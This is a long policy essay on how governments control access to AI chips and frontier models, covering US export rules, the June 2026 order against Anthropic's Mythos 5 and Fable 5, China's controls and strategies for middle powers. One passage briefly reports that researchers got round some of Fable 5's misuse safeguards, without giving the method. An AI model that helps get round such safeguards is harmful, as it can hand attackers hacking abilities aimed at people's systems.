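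American companies are also adopting Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the practice, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that both startups and large companies were choosing these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The report is quite persuasive evidence about pricing, because these companies could easily buy from American developers and the chairs would have preferred that they did.

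Open models don't take much business away from the chip designers. The German server in the example probably contains Nvidia chips with Korean memory, so part of the $20 still goes to the United States and South Korea. The Chinese developer gets none of the money unless the firm pays for the developer's hosted service, so it's unclear how long it will keep giving away its best models. Chinese companies may continue because free models win them users and influence abroad, or they may stop once their models are good enough to sell or their government objects.

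Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind each month. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models in their place. If allied governments adopted the ban before good replacements existed, their firms would lose a cheap alternative and American developers could charge them more.

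## How governments have decided who gets chips and models

Competition keeps American AI cheap for foreign customers only while the US government lets them buy it. The government has restricted exports of the best AI chips since 2022, and in June 2026 it used similar powers to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Close allies have usually been able to buy both chips and models. But the government has changed the rules many times, once within hours, and it still helps decide who may use the models that are best at hacking.

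### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell the best AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. As with CoCom, the United States needed its allies' help, because Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the machines. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023.

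The first version of the rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s. In October 2023 BIS brought the A800 and H800 under the rule too. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, because Chinese buyers might get chips through them.

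The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rule, and in July it said it would allow them again. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it should refuse any application to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

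### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. It divided the world into three groups. The top group was the United States and 18 allies, including Germany, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes this group as generally unrestricted. The bottom group was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could get almost no chips. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts about 120 countries in the middle group.

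Many allies were in the middle group. The top group included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out 19 of NATO's 32, among them Poland, the three Baltic states, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. Israel, Singapore and Kenya were also in the middle group.

A country in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total through 2027, or twice as many if it signed a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the limit. A cloud company from the top group could apply to build more, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

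These limits would hardly have affected Kenya, which had no prospect of buying 50,000 chips. They mattered more to countries planning large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, and to allies that disliked their place in the ranking. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so". Harithas saw a greater risk in how the middle group would adapt in the long run after seeing what American export controls could do.

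BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. American chip companies and many foreign governments had protested. No country faced the limits, so nobody knows how much they would have slowed the spread of AI or whether the excluded allies would have turned to other suppliers.

### Separate deals and new licences

In the same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati agreement would reportedly allow imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the diffusion rule would have allowed over three years. American companies would run most of them, and the Emirates promised to invest in data centres in the United States. The first large approvals for local companies came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department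 allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

A deal of this kind suits a country with plenty of money and energy. The American AI exports programme, which Trump created in July 2025, could reach more countries. It combines chips, models and software into ready-to-use packages for foreign buyers, and the suppliers it selects get faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A package might help a government that can't assemble such a system itself, but it would also make that government more dependent on American suppliers.

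The rules tightened again in 2026. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia, but a rule that took effect on 19 November limits such rentals. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said that companies should not be able to avoid the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

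The November rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that several data centres count as one if their networks let them share work. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

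BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted. The requirement doesn't apply to American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American-owned competitor there can import without one. The exception may make diversion less likely, but it favours American ownership of data centres in these countries, so more of the profit and control will probably go to the United States.

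The position of several countries has changed a great deal since the diffusion rule:

| Country | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, South Korea | No limit on numbers | No licence for ordinary purchases |
| Poland, Kenya | About 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions | No licence for ordinary purchases |
| United Arab Emirates | Same as Poland and Kenya | Licence required |
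| Malaysia, Singapore | Same as Poland and Kenya | Licence required, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| China | Almost none | Licence required, with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |

Poland is better off than it would have been under the diffusion rule, and Singapore is arguably worse off. A Polish company planning a data centre still can't be sure the current rules will last the several years it takes to build one. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 2027 and could change it again.

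### The order of 12 June

Until 2026 the US government mostly controlled who got chips and let companies decide who could use their models. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to let these organisations fix flaws before attackers had models with similar abilities.

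European governments also wanted the model. Stanciuc reports that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it at first. Anthropic added more partners in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

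At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", which in US law means any foreign organisation and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included the German machine-tool maker, the Korean hospital and some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

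Some organisations, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). AISI also lost its early access for a time.

The US government can thus cut off a friendly country's access to a model in less than a day. But the shutdown is weak evidence of how much damage a cut-off would do. Fable 5 was three days old, so few firms could have rebuilt their operations around it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. A hospital that had relied on a model for two years and lost every American alternative at once would have a much harder time. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said that no government had ever before blocked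 a model customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again.

### The refusal to exempt allies

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. The New York Post reported on 16 June that the administration would not grant one, even to a G7 ally (*Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026). An unnamed official called the idea "completely illogical".

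The refusal made some sense if the government was worried that the safeguards didn't work, because Chinese or Russian intelligence officers could open accounts in Britain and pretend to be British. But they could also pretend to be American, and the order would have let Anthropic serve Americans if it could have identified them.

Three diplomats told Reuters that leaders at the summit had discussed a compromise that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who also attended, called for access to be "broad and inclusive". DW reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to end access as a "kill switch" and cited that power to argue for European AI.

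On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, report that there were more than 100, including major companies and government agencies, all in the United States. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model, so a German engineer at an approved American company had access even though the German government did not.

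The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day for users around the world, 18 days after the shutdown began. Allies got it back at the same time as the American public but did not get Mythos 5.

### The security case and its critics

The government argued that foreign spies might use the models to attack the United States. Reuters obtained the letter of 12 June, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary.

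David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a complete failure of the safeguards could give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had kept for a few partners. Stanciuc mentions a government test in which Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours.

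Anthropic disputed that the Amazon researchers had found anything so serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had got the model to do only routine defensive work. In one case this included a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order denied Chinese and Russian intelligence very little that they didn't already have.

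Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it chose the tests. It also says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published technical evidence for its side, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

Some critics suspected a political motive for the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That makes the order look unfair, but it doesn't prove the security concern was false.

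Others emphasised the harm to defenders and allies. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order took the best tools away from people who protect computer systems while China's abilities advanced. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that Washington should have worked with the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes instead of surprising its partners.

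A government probably needs some way to stop the release of a dangerous model quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the administration, but it accepts this need and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The worldwide ban was still poorly suited to the stated threat. It treated a British hospital the same as Russian military intelligence, and the government published no standard that Anthropic could meet to have the ban lifted.

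### Why the government relented

The official reason for lifting the controls was that the risk had changed. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

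Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and computing power for government research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

Commercial pressure may also have helped end the ban. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign customers provide a large part of that industry's revenue, and the administration was trying to persuade other countries to buy complete American AI systems. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* also points out that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. Washington gains less security from withholding American models as Chinese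 models catch up.

Leicht was more doubtful that competition would restrain the government. He told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough in building data centres or producing chips to make the administration reconsider. The refusal at Evian fits this view, because requests for access from Britain and the other G7 countries had little immediate effect.

Fable 5, which had many paying customers, became available to everyone again, while Mythos 5, which had few, stayed restricted. This could reflect commercial interests, but Mythos 5 is also the more dangerous product, so security concerns would have produced the same result.

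Allies probably benefited because Americans had lost access too. American companies and programmers wanted Fable 5 back, and they have more influence in Washington than a Korean hospital does. If AI companies start checking their users' nationality, the government could cut off only foreigners. A future ban would then harm the United States less and might last longer.

### Access since July

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release, according to a report cited by the Center for American Progress.

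In mid-July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun telling companies which organisations could have the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials only make requests, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse.

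NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc expected the official agenda to barely mention access to models like Mythos, although the issue frustrated European members and gave Trump unusual leverage over them. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. They can only do so if they get the model before their adversaries have something similar, so a delay of even a few months could remove much of the benefit.

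Access to the two Anthropic models changed as follows:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public, in the US and abroad | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, in the US and abroad | Approved US organisations, with others to follow in coordination with the government |
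| From 21 August | General public, in the US and abroad | As before, plus code scans for business customers |

In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws, the change that may have helped foreign companies the most. Customers receive a list of problems and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions, which makes the model harder to use for an attack. Anthropic's announcement does not limit the service to American customers, so the German machine-tool maker could probably get much of the protective benefit without direct access to the model.

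A scan is less useful to an allied government, whose cyber agency may want to find out what an attacker could do with the model, test systems it doesn't own or use the model for espionage. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have been testing Mythos for defence and espionage. Allies without direct access therefore fall behind in military and intelligence uses, even if their companies are well protected.

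In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on 13 October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wants early access therefore doesn't know what conditions it must meet.

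In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with a range of remedies short of a complete shutdown. The United States and its allies would eventually recognise each other's reviews. This could give allies a more reliable way to get access than asking at a summit, though they would first have to build agencies that Washington trusted.

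### Whether using a model is an export

It is unclear whether the June order was legal, because export law mainly covers sending things abroad. When a doctor in Seoul asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and the doctor receives only the answer. BIS can control the release of "technology" to a foreigner, even inside the United States, but a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code.

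Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, according to Rozenshtein, but a rule about them would affect only foreign employees who can access them, not ordinary customers. The government could also try to control dangerous answers, such as working attack code, as information needed to use some other controlled item. But the letter named the two models and didn't identify any such item.

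In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The bill was still pending in June.

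The government's best argument may be that access can reveal the technology indirectly. A rival could train its own model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

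The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis for fearing military misuse, given what the models can reportedly do, but found no precedent for using these provisions against all foreigners.

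Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Even a clear ruling against the government would be of limited help to allies, because an order takes effect at once and a lawsuit can easily take longer than 18 days. Congress could also remove most of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

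The November chip rule avoids this problem because BIS controls chip sales but not the rental of computing power. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, which had remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. To restrict another model, the government will probably have to send another letter or write a new rule.

### China's restrictions

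China's rules on AI models apply mostly to use at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control its political content, and many must register their models and pass a security assessment. The rules don't cover services offered only abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China, so the two largest AI industries mostly don't sell to each other's customers, although American firms can download Chinese open-weight models.

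The Chinese government can also legally block exports of AI technology. In 2020 it added several AI techniques, including algorithms for personalised recommendations, to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. The United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok at the time, and the change gave Beijing a say in any deal that included the app's algorithm. China has since let its companies publish the weights of many strong models, but Li's July report that it was tightening control over frontier models suggests this could change.

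If Beijing banned developers from publishing model weights, foreign companies would keep the copies they already had but would not get future versions. A company that used DeepSeek's own servers could lose access within hours, as Anthropic's customers did.

China also influences who gets chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell them, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. That October China announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and chipmaking machines. This would have given Beijing some control over chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, with applications involving the most advanced chips reviewed case by case. China suspended the rules the following month as part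 of a truce with the United States.

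## What countries without frontier developers can do

A country without a frontier developer can bargain for access to foreign models, run open-weight ones, sell something the developers need, or join other countries to build a model of its own. Access costs the least of these, but it is also the easiest to lose. A jointly built frontier model would bring the most independence, but by one estimate it would cost $500 billion, and the European laboratory that seven governments launched in December 2026 starts with a little over €1 billion. The poorest countries have little to bargain with, so they depend more on what richer countries and companies choose to share.

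### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House recommends four approaches for middle powers. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share the effort with other middle powers, or hedge by buying from several suppliers.

| Approach | Example | Main cost | Benefits it can secure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Netherlands | Long investment in one industry | Profits, tax revenue, bargaining power | Customers find a substitute, or a foreign company buys the firm |
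| Align | United Arab Emirates | Money, energy and the freedom to use rival suppliers | Use of the best models, data centres at home | The partner's priorities change |
| Share | France, through the EU | Contributions to joint projects, slower decisions | Computing capacity, a stronger negotiating position | Members disagree or leave |
| Hedge | Japan | Skilled staff and the expense of combining many systems | Use, with an alternative if one supplier fails | Suppliers grow suspicious, or the country gets locked in without noticing |

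A specialist firm is an asset to a country only while the country keeps it. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people saw the sale as a compliment to British AI at the time, but Chatham House now calls it a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such sales.

Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries that face no immediate threat to their existence. Japan is a debatable example of hedging. It buys American chips and cloud services and also pays for Japanese-language models for its own government, but it relies on American protection against China and so can't treat the two countries as interchangeable suppliers. Many countries will mix the approaches. Canada, for example, is building some capacity of its own and forming coalitions on particular issues, as its UN ambassador David Lametti explains in the Council on Foreign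 Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

### Importing on secure terms

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that most middle powers should import frontier AI and plan for it as they would for any other vital supply. Their firms now mostly buy subscriptions, send requests to a developer's servers or download foreign open-weight models. The developers set the terms and often change their prices and products. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with them that specify what the government receives and give guarantees to private customers. OpenAI already has agreements with individual countries, but most are too limited to supply a whole economy. A broader technology deal between Britain and the United States came closer to what Leicht proposes, but then stalled.

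The agreements would have to deal with risks of very different severity. A supplier might raise its prices. A country can limit this by staying able to switch suppliers, for instance by refusing data-centre deals that tie it to one developer's models. A supplier short of chips might also slow its service to foreigners and keep the capacity for its own research or for customers at home. Countries can't stockpile AI as they can oil, so Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and the importing country itself.

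In the worst case, a country loses all access to frontier models. Leicht recommends preparing for this with secure data centres for national-security work and a weaker fallback model from a dependable ally, such as one made by the French company Mistral. Preparing the whole economy would be too expensive.

To get good terms, a country needs something to offer. Leicht suggests building data centres quickly and renting them to American companies, in return for a promise that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. A company with billions of dollars invested there would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. Leicht also wants governments to stop foreigners from buying up advanced factories cheaply, because someone will still have to test and make the medicines and robots that AI designs.

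A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running after the US government's order to the company in June 2026. A data centre in Frankfurt would not have helped much either if an American company ran it. A promise of equal treatment would have done little, since Americans lost the model too. Secure contracts therefore protect a country quite well against commercial problems but much less well against US government orders. Lobbying might help with such orders, but only after they have taken effect.

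### Building a frontier model together

Training a model is like writing a book and running it is like printing copies, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site. The cost of writing is the same however many people read the book. A group of countries could therefore split the cost of training, after which each would run its own copies on its own computers and keep its data at home. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the memo behind the piece, give these projections:

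| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Most expensive computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the 2028 training run equally, each would pay $660 million. They would already have some hardware, including Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The memo's precedents include CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers. Airbus succeeded, but it was founded in 1970 and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year.

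Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost far higher, at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and compensation to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
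| Foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

These are one person's guesses, and Leicht claims only that they are of the right order of magnitude. They exceed the memo's figures mainly because the memo's figures cover only the largest cluster and the largest training run. Leicht's cover roughly what one major American developer plans to build, including the computers for experiments and for the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. The memo's figures also look low already. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, so five months' rent exceeds the memo's price for the leading cluster of 2026.

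The European Union, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are most likely to take part, could find the money, since $500 billion over four years is about half a percent of their combined output in that time. Finding the people would be harder. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who grew up in France or India and now have very well-paid jobs in California. Leicht budgets $5–8 million a year for each of 150 senior researchers. They would bring their former employers' methods with them, much as Samuel Slater brought Arkwright's, although this will work less well as companies tell each employee less.

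The project would also start late. Leicht expects a first rough model within months of the first data centres opening and a frontier model perhaps two years after the launch. Until then, the project's engineers would depend on American coding agents, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models to develop rival models.

The United States could do a lot to stop the project. It could refuse to license the roughly three million advanced chips the project would need, nearly all from Nvidia, and it could offer one member a generous deal to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely so heavily on American security guarantees. He ultimately thinks the project won't happen. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay's honesty about what the project would take but worries that it could be used as an argument for doing nothing.

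Leicht also rejects cheaper strategies, such as having a company copy the leading models a few months behind. If the United States locks its best models away, the company can't see what to copy, and if the models stay on sale, importing them costs less. This is a strong argument if access is permanently open or permanently closed, but it neglects temporary cut-offs. During a cut-off of a few weeks or months, a hospital would much rather have last year's model than none, which is why Leicht's own import plan includes a fallback.

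On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

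That is roughly one four-hundredth of Leicht's budget and less than half the projected price of a single leading training run in 2027. The laboratory can't match the American companies by doing what they do, but it could still train good specialised models, find a cheaper method or give Europe more people who understand frontier AI. The sums may grow, since eight large European companies also promised that week to work together on AI projects, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports.

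### Open-weight models and adoption

Using an open-weight model is the cheapest way for a country to gain independence, since it pays only for chips, electricity and staff. The country can also run its own tests on the model to learn something about the risks.

ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business uses, so firms choose on price. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged about a seventh as much for its V4 model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.7, though the US government's testers judged V4 about eight months behind the frontier. By that month Chinese models handled over 45 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many models, up from less than 2 percent in October 2024.

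A firm that switches to Chinese open-weight models becomes dependent on their developers instead. It can't see what data the developer used or be sure that the model has no hidden flaws. It will get the next version only if Chinese companies and the Chinese government still want to release it. The US government may also object, as it did when its allies bought telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Open-weight models from other countries avoid some of these problems, but Abecassis and colleagues note that licences can restrict their use too. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications.

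If near-frontier models are good enough, a government might do better to spend its money on getting people to use them. *The Race Worth Winning*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and public services. Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this view, as does the European Central Bank survey in which firms blamed their low use of AI on a lack of skills. Training programmes and better digital records would still be useful if a country changed suppliers.

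Whether the best model is necessary depends on the work. If a new material takes two years to reach production, a German manufacturer loses little by discovering it three months after an American rival. But a bank's security team may face attackers who have something close to the best model. Leicht also expects competition to become so tight that small differences between models decide which firms survive, as tiny differences in speed already do in high-frequency trading. So far, the evidence for the security concern is much better than the evidence for Leicht's prediction about ordinary firms.

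Adopting AI does little for a country's tax revenue. *The Race Worth Winning* warns that income may move both from workers to owners of capital and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. A government could then have trouble paying for its AI-assisted public services, even if they are excellent.

### How much bargaining power allies have

The companies that make chips and chipmaking machines look like the allies' best asset. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, proposes that allies supply chips to the United States in exchange for frontier AI. Under this proposal, if the United States refuses and China offers access instead, the allies should stop sending chips and be willing to side with China.

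Carrying out this threat would be costly, because ASML and TSMC earn their profits from the customers they would be cutting off. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, which the United States could withhold in retaliation. A halt in sales of new machines would also work slowly, since it would mainly affect the chips of future years, while Washington has shown that it can end access to a model in an afternoon. A halt in deliveries of chips or memory would hurt sooner, but those come from Taiwan and South Korea.

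Taiwan and South Korea have the most to lose from a quarrel with the United States over access to better AI, because they depend on it for their defence. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 US troops. Few would believe either country if it promised to side with China. European countries have somewhat more freedom, but Leicht points out that the United States could respond with tariffs, share less intelligence, or put pressure on them over Ukraine.

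Allies have sometimes pushed back against Washington even while depending on its protection. In the 1950s, when the United States was defending Western Europe, its CoCom partners got the list of embargoed goods cut by more than half. They were defending their own right to sell, which is easier than making another country share. Modest demands are therefore more promising than large ones. Leicht would use the threat over chip supplies only to persuade Washington to keep selling chips to a joint project. Nvidia would probably support that demand, because it needs both the suppliers and the customers.

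The American government leads Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the AI supply chain, and in November 2026 it tried to turn this into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to possibly losing freedom over their own regulations. The US seems to want their signatures, so they could ask for guaranteed access to models in return, but they would have to do so before signing.

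Energy is a weaker asset because many countries can offer it. The United Arab Emirates got good terms by combining it with a lot of money. Large markets may be more useful. American AI companies need foreign revenue, and governments are big customers that can make several developers compete for the same contract. But a full boycott would hurt the boycotting country's own firms first. The G7's requests at Evian also produced no immediate results, even though its members are among the industry's best customers.

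The Forethought essay also considers what would happen if the United States accepted a deal and broke it after building a superintelligence that no longer needed allied chips. It suggests that allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if access ended. No US president seems likely to agree to this, least of all for countries that American forces protect. The worry about a broken deal is still reasonable, because if Davidson and Kokotajlo are right that a leader could eventually replace its foreign suppliers, allies have more bargaining power now than they will have later.

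### Benefit sharing with developing countries

Few developing countries have a supplier as important to the AI industry as ASML. India has a very large market, OpenAI's second largest in 2025. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India could demand better terms for poorer countries as well as for itself. Most other developing countries depend on benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues consider how to share resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

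The most obvious resource is compute. Countries could jointly own a pool of chips, or donors could pay for time on rented ones. Rented time is easier to adjust to a country's needs but also easier for the donor to withdraw. Compute is of little use without people who can program it, and skilled people often leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there. Dennis and colleagues therefore want donors to pay for training and for jobs at home, and to prioritize electricity and internet access where people lack them.

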